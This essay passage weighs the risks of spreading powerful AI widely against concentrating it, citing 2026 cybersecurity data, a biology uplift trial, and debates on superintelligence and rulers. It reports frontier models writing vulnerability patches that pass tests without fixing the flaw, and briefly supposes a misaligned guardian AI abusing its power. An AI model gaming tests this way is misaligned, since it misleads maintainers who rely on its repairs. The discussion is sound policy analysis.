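*On the vulnerable world hypothesis* rightly objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, but even one in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Most of them would probably lack the skill or patience to carry out a complicated plan, and a very capable AI could provide both.

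Bostrom also doubts that reducing the number of such people would help much. If one attacker is enough and there are 8,000, halving the number still leaves 4,000. He suggests that halving it might reduce the overall risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5–10%. In the example with 100 million users, halving the number of attempts would almost halve the yearly risk, because the example assumes an average of only one attempt every ten years. Trying to change people's minds is therefore more worthwhile if serious attempts are rare.

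Another criticism is that technologies build on one another rather than appearing at random, like balls drawn from an urn. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that researchers could map these dependencies and identify dangerous technologies in advance. Such a map would help governments decide what to restrict, but it might also show attackers where to look. If many people had AI that could do advanced research, all of them would have to avoid the dangerous areas to prevent harm.

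Ćirković also warns that the strict surveillance Bostrom discusses as a remedy could create more would-be destroyers. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Communist persecution makes her despise humanity. The example is fictional, so it shows how this might happen but not how often.

Better defences might make such surveillance unnecessary. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* suggests that very good vaccines or protective equipment could also stop a deliberately started pandemic. This would work only if people had the protection before the disease spread too far.

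Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making it easier for small groups to cause mass destruction, and warns against relying too much on governance. But past technology is a limited guide to advanced AI, because it never gave ordinary people an expert adviser on every subject.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen says people will probably discover "recipes for ruin", simple instructions, inexpensive to follow, that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. But he points out that a recipe may be ruinous only in certain circumstances. A pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune, and missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield is built first. The order in which people invent things therefore matters, which is a reason to develop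 defences before spreading the AI that makes them necessary. Nielsen adds that some recipes may have no defence.

### Why one dangerous domain may be enough

AI has no single offence-defence balance. Defenders might eventually find every flaw in a program, but they might never be able to stop every missile. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that no technology has a fixed balance, because the result depends largely on strategy and politics. It makes a partial exception for biotechnology, where it describes some work on speeding up defences as very promising.

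Defending one domain well doesn't make up for defending another badly, because attackers can choose where to attack. Suppose there are ten domains in which AI might help someone cause a catastrophe, and the yearly risk is 0.1% in each of nine and 10% in the tenth. The total yearly risk is then about 10.8%, and perfect defences in the nine safer domains would reduce it only to 10%.

Developers could try to block the most dangerous abilities in the models they release, but they might still have unrestricted versions themselves, which would give them an advantage over everyone else. People can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its restrictions. So even if everyone's AI protected them well against hackers, fraudsters and armies, one person with a pathogen could still devastate the world.

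## What does the evidence from cybersecurity and biology show?

Cybersecurity is the easiest field in which to check whether AI has helped attackers or defenders more, because security firms count software flaws, repairs and attacks. Evidence about biological weapons is much scarcer, and the worst biological attack could do far more harm than the worst cyberattack.

In his essay for Meta, Mark Zuckerberg writes that if only one person had an AI with superhuman hacking skills, that person could probably break into almost any system. But he predicts that if everyone had one, every system would become more secure than it is today, because people would use the AI to harden and update it. He compares this to open-source software, which he thinks has proved safer because more people can look for flaws in it. He also expects superintelligence to make most of the world's code "verifiably secure",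 so that people could prove a program had no flaws of certain kinds.

For this to work, AI has to find the flaws, and somebody then has to repair them before an attacker uses them.

### How many flaws did people find in 2026?

Researchers and companies register newly discovered software flaws in a public catalogue. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November 2026. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150, and a VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to AI. Both 2026 counts exceeded a forecast of about 66,000 for the whole year, which APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) relayed in July.

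Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck had evidence that they had exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%, and this share has stayed fairly steady during 2026. The share was smaller still in Microsoft's October security update. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Microsoft averaged about 100 advisories a month before June but released 1,415 in October. Attackers had exploited one of those 1,415.

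The number of exploited flaws still rises when their share of a growing total stays steady. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives a count of 495 for the first half of the year. If the firm counted the same way in November, attackers started using more than 850 others in the next four and a half months, over twice as many per month.

Other estimates of the growth differ. Cisco's research unit Talos found that published flaws had risen 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws had risen 37%. *CISA KEV 2026* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports 324 additions to that list by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025. Google put the growth in exploitation at almost 100%, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026).

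By most counts, the discovery of software flaws has grown faster than their exploitation. If every system were already becoming safer, we would expect exploitation to fall, but none of the counts shows that. Attackers have also become quicker. According to VulnCheck, the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

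VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. The Next Web reported that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the firm, concluded that AI-assisted discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". This suggests that most of the flaws found with AI aren't ones attackers are eager to use. But it doesn't show how much AI helps attackers, because criminals who find a flaw with AI don't register it, and their victims usually can't tell how the criminals found it.

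The record of 2026 does not fully test Zuckerberg's claim, because developers restricted the models that were best at hacking, and the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind in that skill. Once everyone has the same AI, attackers may do better, but so may the defenders who now lack it.

### Has AI sped up repairs as much as discovery?

Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws and reports them to the maintainers, the people who look after each program. Its public ledger shows how many flaws get through each stage. These are the figures that Anthropic (2026) published for 2 November:

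| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic had not reported most of the possible flaws, because people must first reproduce each one and judge how serious it is. Anthropic calls this human review the "rate limiting step".

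VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. It counts 217 repairs and notes that Anthropic added 11,813 findings between 8 September and 2 November but only 15 repairs. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are flaws the ledger marks as fixed, whereas the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never answered Anthropic's report. The larger number is therefore a better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may help explain its tone.

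Even by the larger number, repairs are falling behind reports. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). If the counts are comparable, the share of flaws repaired rose from 6% to 12% by November, but the number of unrepaired flaws rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

Large companies have done better. The ledger doesn't include the flaws they find in their own products. After the first weeks, Anthropic reported that one release by the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many repairs as usual. Microsoft's October release had about 14 times as many repairs as its earlier average. These numbers can mislead too, since some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, argues that defenders can't tell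 how much risk remains from a count of repairs.

Volunteers don't have a staff like Microsoft's to handle reports of flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. They judged six to be minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Checking a false report can take hours that a volunteer could have spent repairing a real flaw. Since late October, curl has told people to report less serious flaws in public so that more people can help assess and fix them, although attackers can read those reports too.

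AI could also write the repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complicated flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program worked. The success rate was low. The models often blocked some exploits but not others, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw. A maintainer who trusted such a repair might be worse off than one who knew the flaw was still there.

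The researchers chose difficult flaws, and there are stronger models now, so AI may already be better at this. Talos also expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has searched the world's old code. This would fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument that attackers gain first and defenders later. But so far, AI has sped up finding flaws much more than repairing them, especially outside the largest companies.

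### The PHP emergency of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a website's server without logging in.

Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported at the time. The flaws affected versions going back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012. This seems to support Zuckerberg's view that more AI means more security. However, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that PHP's small team of maintainers had known about the problem two years earlier. PHP is open source and millions of people depend on it, but neither fact led to an earlier repair.

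Technical details then leaked before the patches were ready. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that observers recorded the first attempted attacks on 17 October, four days before the patches were released. Many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the patching. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026).

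PHP released the fixes on 21 October, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install them. Defenders had an important advantage, because one fix to PHP could protect every site that installed it. But many servers run old versions of PHP, and the fixes covered only version 7.4 and later. If a shop's website dates from 2014 and the person who built it has retired, there may be nobody to update it, even if the shopkeeper has a very good AI assistant.

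Attempted break-ins increased soon after the release. The security firm OffSeq, which uses decoy servers to record attacks, reported in *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) that suspicious requests came from only nine internet addresses in the first 48 hours. The decoys could not show whether any of these requests would have worked. By 26 October attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

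The attacks caused harm. Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* on 28 October that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls after attacks on targets in four countries, and had breached a network connected to the US government.

By December, Irei was asking whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle this, since there might have been many more if people hadn't rushed to install the patches.

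The emergency supports part of Zuckerberg's argument. AI helped to find dangerous flaws, and defenders could repair them quickly once they had to. But giving everyone the AI would not have provided PHP with more maintainers or made owners update forgotten websites. His claim is plausible for maintained systems but much weaker for neglected ones, unless people let AI install repairs without approval. A bad repair could then break millions of sites at once.

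### How much does AI help novices in a biology laboratory?

A person who wanted to misuse biology would need practical skills as well as information. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could make up for a lack of those skills. They randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, one that could use mid-2025 AI models and one that had to rely on the internet. Both groups did a core set of tasks in a real laboratory.

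About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times.

This is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they made no difference. So few people in either group finished that a trial of this size would probably have failed to detect even a doubling of the completion rate. The trial also doesn't show how much AI would help someone who already had some training.

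The main limit is the age of the models. Developers have released several generations since, and their own assessments are more worrying. Anthropic has one risk threshold for models that might help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for new kinds. In September, in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

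These assessments are consistent with the trial. Anthropic was judging whether newer models could be dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, whereas Hong and colleagues measured how much older ones helped a group of beginners. A company may also treat a model as dangerous because it can't rule out the danger. Neither kind of evidence shows how many beginners would succeed with today's best AI. A new trial could help, but preparing, running and analysing one takes months, and by then developers may have released better models.

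An average can also hide the cases that matter most. If a model gave the necessary skill to only one user in 10,000, a trial with 153 people would almost certainly not include such a user. But 100 million users would include 10,000 of them, and a few might want to hurt others.

Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He would change strategy if harmful examples began to appear. Waiting for examples is reasonable if the first incidents are small, but the change would come too late if the first one were a pandemic.

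### Who should get a new model first?

Project Glasswing was a large trial of defender-first access, in which Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview early to selected organisations. It began on 7 April 2026 with about 50 organisations, which searched their own software for flaws, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). Anthropic later invited about 150 more in over 15 countries. In October it merged the project with its programme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

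The project has helped some defenders. Besides the repairs at large companies, Anthropic says that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. The ledger partly addresses the second complaint. It contains a digital fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later check that Anthropic has not changed the details.

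The drawback is that about 200 organisations, chosen by Anthropic, had better AI than everyone else for a time. A partner could gain an advantage over smaller competitors, whose products would have more unrepaired flaws. One way to reduce this inequality is to share the results instead of the model. Open-source projects can now ask Anthropic to scan their code, so even a project run by a single volunteer can get a list of flaws to repair. But the volunteer still depends on Anthropic and can't use the model for other work.

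Zuckerberg would give the government an even earlier start by having labs share checkpoints of unfinished models and send technical staff. He says this would not delay the public's access or cause an imbalance of power. Yet he also suggests the government might need "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems, during which it would have AI that no citizen could match.

A government might also use the flaws it found. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Windows secret so that it could use it for spying. Hackers later leaked the agency's tools, and in 2017 the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers in British hospitals. An independent body could require the government to report flaws to the companies that can repair them, but citizens would have trouble checking that the government had reported them all. An unfinished model may also miss flaws that the finished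 one can find.

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that once a frontier model can do something, cheaper models will soon be able to do it too. She argues that permanently keeping the ability from everyone would require very intrusive controls. She proposes that society instead use the time before the ability becomes common, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for it.

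For hacking, this buffer seems to be about six or seven months, the time open-weight models take to catch up. Almost seven months into Project Glasswing, maintainers had repaired only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. That figure somewhat understates the maintainers' pace, because Anthropic had sent many of the reports only recently. Even so, the present buffer seems too short for software that volunteers maintain. PHP's maintainers had a two-year head start on their problem and still had to fix it in an emergency.

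Toner's idea doesn't need a new restriction if the buffer comes from the ordinary lag between expensive and cheap AI. The leading developers and their customers still stay ahead while the buffer lasts. Extending it would mean withholding models from the public for longer, which widens the internal–public gap if developers keep using them. Stepwise release in its simplest form has no buffer, since everyone, including criminals, gets each model at the same time.

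A compromise would be to give defenders a short, fixed head start and forbid developers to use the new model for AI research during that time. This would limit how far anyone could get ahead. But the head start could end before hospitals and power companies had fixed their systems, and if developers kept extending it, outsiders would again have to judge whether the developers were being careful or holding on to power.

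### Can society defend itself without restricting AI?

Another approach is to let everyone have the AI and make attacks harder by other means. Zuckerberg wants governments to control the production and distribution of materials that could be used to make biological or chemical weapons, because he expects physical things to be easier to control than knowledge. The Intelligence Curse recommends that sellers of dangerous biological materials check who is buying them and keep records, much as banks do to prevent money laundering.

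Controls on materials leave everyone's AI equally good, but they make access to science less equal. A university with a purchasing department can easily prove that its laboratory is genuine, but an independent researcher or a new laboratory in a poor country might wait months for an order or never get it. Hong and colleagues' results fit the idea that AI advice isn't enough without practical skill, but their trial did not test whether controls on materials would work. A superintelligence might find ways around the controls, or operate laboratory robots for people without practical skill.

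Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that favour defence. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) he called this "d/acc", where the "d" stands for "defensive" and for words such as "decentralized" and "democratic". He prefers defences like vaccines and well-designed air filters, which protect everyone without a central authority deciding who is good and who is bad. A system that monitors everyone's conversations would need such an authority.

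Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine support this approach in *The Intelligence Curse*. They would install ultraviolet lights in ventilation systems to kill airborne germs, much as water treatment ended typhoid epidemics. They also hope AI will make it cheap enough to prove that ordinary programs are secure, which Zuckerberg also expects. They want governments to fund such projects on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines.

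They don't rely on any one defence. If three independent layers each stopped 80% of attacks, only 0.8% would get through all three. But the layers might share a weakness. A new disease that spread without symptoms could get past both doctors and travel checks. A proof that a bank's software is secure doesn't stop a criminal from tricking an employee into making a payment.

Defensive acceleration preserves the most equality in access to AI, since it doesn't require anyone to have a worse model. The protection itself could still be unequal. A new office tower might get ultraviolet lights years before an old school does, and people in rich countries would probably get vaccines first. Defensive acceleration also takes time. AI might design a good vaccine in a day, but a company would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

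The evidence from 2026 is least useful as a guide to superintelligence where it depends on human work. People still had to approve repairs, install updates and do the laboratory work. If AI did all of this, defence could become much faster, but attackers would also no longer need skill or patience. The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December also show that one discovery can force defenders to replace protections in many systems at once.

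Buterin accepts that defences may not be ready in time. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), he suggested that, if stronger measures became necessary, governments should be able to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years to give people time to prepare. This would require enough central control to switch off most of the world's AI hardware, including the computers that run people's own assistants.

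## If some attacks cannot be stopped, is concentrated power safer?

Better vaccines, air filters and software would protect people from many attacks, but some weapons may have no affordable defence. If AI made such a weapon cheap, giving everyone AI would amount to giving everyone the weapon. Some people therefore think a few governments, or even one person, should control the most powerful AI.

### The argument from an unstoppable weapon

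The LessWrong post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* sets out this argument. It is apparently by Felix Choussat and from 2025. AI Frontiers describes Choussat as a researcher on the geopolitics of AI at the Center for AI Safety. The argument has five steps:

1. Advanced AI could help people make cheap and extremely destructive weapons.
2. The cost of training an AI with a given ability falls quickly, so more people could have such an AI each year.
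3. At least one of these weapons will be impossible, or far too expensive, to defend against.
4. Threats of retaliation won't prevent its use once many people have it, because some of them will be irrational, reckless or willing to die.
5. Somebody must therefore stop dangerous AI from spreading before it gets cheap, and needs to be stronger than everyone else to do so.

Choussat expects the United States and China to take over the first laboratories to build superintelligence. The two governments might then leave everyone else powerless against them by keeping superintelligence to themselves, much as the United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

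The argument holds even if only one weapon is unstoppable. *AI and Cheap Weapons* describes a possible example, mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could also exist in a mirror-image form, like left and right gloves, but all known life uses the same versions. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules. A mirror-image bacterium might therefore multiply inside people, animals and plants without setting off their defences, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it.

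Nobody has made a mirror-image bacterium, and in 2024 scientists writing in *Science* recommended against making one unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The work is still so difficult and expensive that a small number of laboratories can prevent it by choosing not to do it. An AI that could do the difficult steps for anyone would remove that protection.

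Choussat also argues that defenders have to spend much more than attackers. A country might prepare for one pandemic when an attacker could start two, or spend hundreds of billions of dollars on missile interceptors when an enemy could hide a bomb in a shipping container. Choussat claims that the cost of defence grows exponentially with the number of threats, but doesn't demonstrate this. If each threat needed its own defence, defending against ten times as many threats would cost ten times as much. The cost would rise faster if defenders had to prepare for combinations of threats, since ten diseases can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190. It would rise more slowly if one defence, such as a good air filter, worked against many diseases.

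The third step is the most uncertain. It resembles Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which Choussat has since called likely correct. In a reply to the post, a commenter, apparently the LessWrong user cousin_it, doubts that a handful of people will ever be able to defeat the strongest powers, because biological weapons are slow and drone swarms can stop other drone swarms. But a small group could kill a large part of humanity without defeating an army.

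### Would safe distribution require total surveillance?

The alignment researcher Seth Herd adds in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) that wide distribution might defeat its own purpose. The essay grew out of a debate with cousin_it about what one or a few people would do with a powerful, obedient AI.

Herd compares AI with firearms. A gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but an AI that can design new weapons and better AI is more like "a gun that can turn into a nuke". If most people had such an AI, everyone's safety would depend on stopping every owner who wanted to commit mass murder. Herd thinks defences might work for a while, but not against every weapon that AI could invent.

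The alternative is to stop people from building the weapons. At first, inspectors might only have to watch large factories and data centres. As manufacturing and computing became more efficient, people could do the same work in smaller facilities, including ones underground, under the sea or in orbit. Inspectors would eventually have to know what every computer and workshop was doing. Whoever ran this surveillance would have the concentrated power that supporters of wide distribution want to prevent.

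This is a serious problem for wide distribution, but concentration doesn't avoid it. To remain the only owner of a superintelligence, a ruler would also have to find every hidden computer on which a rival might build one. The main difference is that with wide distribution, the people under surveillance would have good AI of their own, which might at least help them discover if the inspectors were spying on an opposition party.

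Herd's argument applies only to AI that could threaten humanity's survival. He thinks giving people today's open-weight models probably makes the world safer, and he would rather nobody built superintelligence until people understood it better. He also says he would be undecided between concentration and distribution if he weren't worried about alignment. More owners mean more chances for someone to build a superintelligence that nobody can control.

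### Would a ruler without rivals be kind?

Herd thinks that competition for power corrupts people, and that completely secure power "probably purifies". This contradicts the usual objection to concentrated power, which is that it corrupts the people who hold it.

Herd argues that past rulers mistreated people for reasons that would no longer apply. Rulers risked torture and death if they lost power. They wanted wealth that other people produced, as when King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congolese to obtain rubber. Their subordinates also misled them. One Soviet regional party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev to triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production later collapsed.

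A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe and rich and could get an honest answer to any question. Herd believes that most people wish others well and behave better when they feel secure, so such a ruler would probably improve over decades or centuries. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99% and the chance of a very bad one at 1–10%, but stresses that he is very uncertain.

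Generosity would also cost such a ruler very little. If the economy grew to 1,000 times its present size, the ruler could give away 0.1% of its output and provide people with as much as the whole world produces today. Choussat similarly argues that in a small ruling group, a few members with a slight preference for helping others could pay for everyone to live very well.

cousin_it replies that people also have an urge to dominate others, and that in many people it is stronger than the urge to help. Leopold treated the Belgians much better than the Congolese, and cousin_it thinks the difference was how much power he had over each. Herd would answer that a ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't need anyone's rubber. But cousin_it points out that the early United States didn't need the Native Americans' labour either, and drove them off their land. A ruler with unlimited land might still prefer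 to fill it with other creatures.

Rulers want some things that only other people can give, such as obedience, admiration and victory over a critic. A superintelligence could build a ruler a thousand palaces without satisfying the wish to see an old enemy humiliated. A well-meaning ruler could be dangerous too. One with strong religious beliefs might feed and house everyone while forcing gay people into conversion therapy, sincerely believing that both were kind.

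An honest AI adviser would help only a ruler who wanted to listen. Herd expects that rulers would have to ask their AI to flatter them and would remember having asked. cousin_it expects rulers to choose an obedient yes-man from the start. Herd concedes that leaders tend to attract flatterers and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that they might tell their AI to flatter them and avoid such questions too.

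History can't settle the disagreement, because nobody has ever had such secure power. That weakens the comparison with Leopold, but it also leaves Herd with only indirect evidence from psychology. Even by his estimate, up to one in ten such rulers might be terrible, and nobody could remove them. As Dickens (2026) writes in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, people would keep their civil liberties after superintelligence only if those who controlled it allowed them to.

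Choussat suggests that kinder members of a ruling group could protect the public by threatening retaliation. North Korea's nuclear weapons deter the much stronger United States from overthrowing the North Korean government, and an altruist with an unstoppable weapon could likewise deter colleagues who wanted to get rid of everybody else. The reply to the post counters that North Korea's weapons protect a brutal government, while its citizens have nothing to threaten it with. A cruel member of the ruling group could use the same kind of weapon to stop the altruists from interfering.

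Herd thinks a small group sharing one superintelligence would be safer than a single ruler, because an exceptionally bad person would be less likely to gain full control. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* adds that people may think more carefully about their values if they regularly meet equals who disagree with them. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from having ten to 100 rulers instead of one. But people who seized power together would probably have similar backgrounds and opinions, so they might not challenge one another much.

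### Did ordinary people gain power by being dangerous?

cousin_it doesn't think people should rely on a ruler's kindness at all. In his view, ordinary people became politically important when firearms allowed a peasant with a little training to kill a knight, and democracy followed. Being useful was not enough, since a slave in a diamond mine produces great wealth and remains a slave. He therefore thinks that cheap weapons of attack can be good for ordinary people.

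Historical research supports part of this. In 1954 the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that societies tend to be more equal when their rulers need a large share of the population to fight. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that European elites gave more people the vote in the nineteenth century largely because they feared revolution. In 1918, after many men who could not vote had fought in the First World War, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men.

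But people who can threaten their rulers don't always get democracy. The Chinese had gunpowder by the ninth century, but when a rebel from a peasant family overthrew the ruling dynasty in 1368, he made himself emperor, and China kept its emperors until 1912. Prussia conscripted ordinary men for most of the nineteenth century, yet its electoral system gave roughly the richest 5% of voters as much influence as the poorest 80%.

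Other people gained the vote without weapons. Women in New Zealand won it in 1893 through petitions and campaigning. That year, Belgian workers used a general strike to win votes for all men, although richer and better educated men got extra votes. The strike succeeded because employers needed the workers and could not easily force them to work. The slave in the diamond mine is just as useful but cannot refuse to work. Ordinary people's power has therefore depended on their ability to withhold work as well as to fight, and a ruler with a superintelligence might not need them as workers or soldiers.

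Wide distribution of AI could give people a new way to threaten the powerful, but some threats wouldn't be credible. A peasant can aim a gun at one cruel landlord, but a contagious disease would also kill the peasant's family, so only someone willing to lose everything could credibly threaten to release it. The weapons that make Choussat's argument frightening would be poor tools for defending democracy. Ordinary people would gain more from AI that helped them expose a ruler's crimes or disable the drones sent to arrest them.

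Herd accepts that armed civilians who can't defeat an army may still make oppression harder. He doubts this would work against a superintelligence, because its owner could manipulate the news so that people who died resisting inspired nobody.

### How do the two risks compare?

The calculation for many users also works for a few powerful ones. Suppose three people or governments control the only superintelligences, and each has a 3% chance per year of committing a grave abuse, such as permanently ending free elections or killing a large group of opponents. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9% a year. That is close to the yearly chance of a catastrophe if 100 million users each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing one.

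| Who has the most powerful AI | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with a 3% yearly chance of grave abuse | 3% | 26% |
| Three holders with a 3% chance each | 8.7% | 60% |
| Three holders with a 0.1% chance each | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| 100 million users, with no defence | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 million users, with defenders stopping 99 of 100 attempts | 0.1% | 1.0% |

All these probabilities are invented, and modest changes to them reverse the result. Concentration looks much safer if rulers are trustworthy and defences are weak, but distribution looks much safer if rulers are worse and defences are strong.

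Institutional design also matters. The table assumes that any of the three holders could commit the abuse alone. If two had to cooperate, and each independently had a 3% chance of being willing in a given year, the yearly risk would fall from 8.7% to about 0.3%. However, three governments with a common interest in staying in power would not be independent.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post for Forethought, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. It combines gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings.

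Most of that risk involves a head of government. Company leaders acting without one account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because their own government could see them becoming too powerful and stop them. This is a problem for Choussat's argument, which relies on the American and Chinese governments to prevent disasters. Putting AI under a government's control could remove a danger from companies while increasing the larger danger from heads of government.

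The estimate doesn't measure how bad such an outcome would be. Herd estimates a 1–10% chance that a single ruler would rule terribly. If the same range applied to these small groups, the overall risk of terrible rule by such a group would be about 0.2–2.3%. If half of them ruled terribly, it would be 11.5%. So people who agree on how likely concentration is could still disagree greatly about whether to accept it.

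Some disasters are much easier to recover from than others. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, but the population eventually recovered. Dictatorships have also ended, often because the dictator died or the army changed sides. A ruler whose AI could prevent ageing and command an army of robots might face neither threat. A permanent dictatorship could therefore do more lasting damage than a terrible pandemic, but human extinction would be worse than a dictatorship that people might one day escape.

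Forethought has explored how many people should share power if a few would do exceptional good and a few would destroy everything. A simplified version shows the problem. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would use great power exceptionally well, that one in a million would destroy everything, and that a single destroyer is enough:

| Number of people with power | Chance that at least one is exceptionally good | Chance that none is a destroyer | Chance of both |
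|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | Almost 100% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 99% | 63% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 37% | 37% |
| 100,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

In this example, the best number of people to hold power is far larger than a small ruling group and far smaller than everyone. Forethought's own model also includes people whose goals conflict with those of the exceptionally good. With destroyers included, the best number is about 10,000. But Forethought considers it rather unlikely that one person could destroy so much, and without destroyers the best number in its models is up to about a million. It warns that the results are very sensitive to guesses. The models also leave out fairness and the likelihood that people who seize power are worse than average.

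Since nobody has good estimates, some people argue about who bears the burden of proof. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the computer scientist and novelist Naam (2026) places it on those who want concentration, arguing that societies with many centres of power have done the most for people's freedom and well-being. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he calls concentrated power the greatest risk and says that hypothetical dangers aren't enough to justify it. But the first evidence of an unstoppable weapon might be its use. Evidence that people had trusted the wrong ruler could also come too late, because they could not reverse a permanent dictatorship.

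### Are there safer arrangements in between?

*Windows on Theory*'s *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns that measures against one of these dangers can make the other worse, and that neither extreme is likely to go well. People have suggested several compromises, but each gives someone a power they could abuse.

One compromise is to give everyone powerful AI with the most dangerous uses removed. Choussat imagines a superhuman AI medical researcher that anyone could use to develop medicines but that would refuse to design biological weapons. A central authority would check each system before release and might monitor it afterwards. People would get most of the benefits for health and science, but the authority would keep the unrestricted version and decide what counted as dangerous. It could, for instance, forbid AI from finding flaws in police surveillance software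 on the grounds that criminals might exploit those flaws.

Another option is to give people AI of their own and have a stronger "guardian" AI that only stops them from building superweapons or more powerful AI. If it worked, people could govern themselves in every other respect. Herd objects that whoever controlled the guardian could probably turn it against them. An AI that can find and shut down a secret weapons laboratory can also do the same to an opposition newspaper. Its makers could try to prevent this by making its instructions impossible to change, but then nobody could correct a mistake in them. If the guardian was misaligned, it would abuse its power itself.

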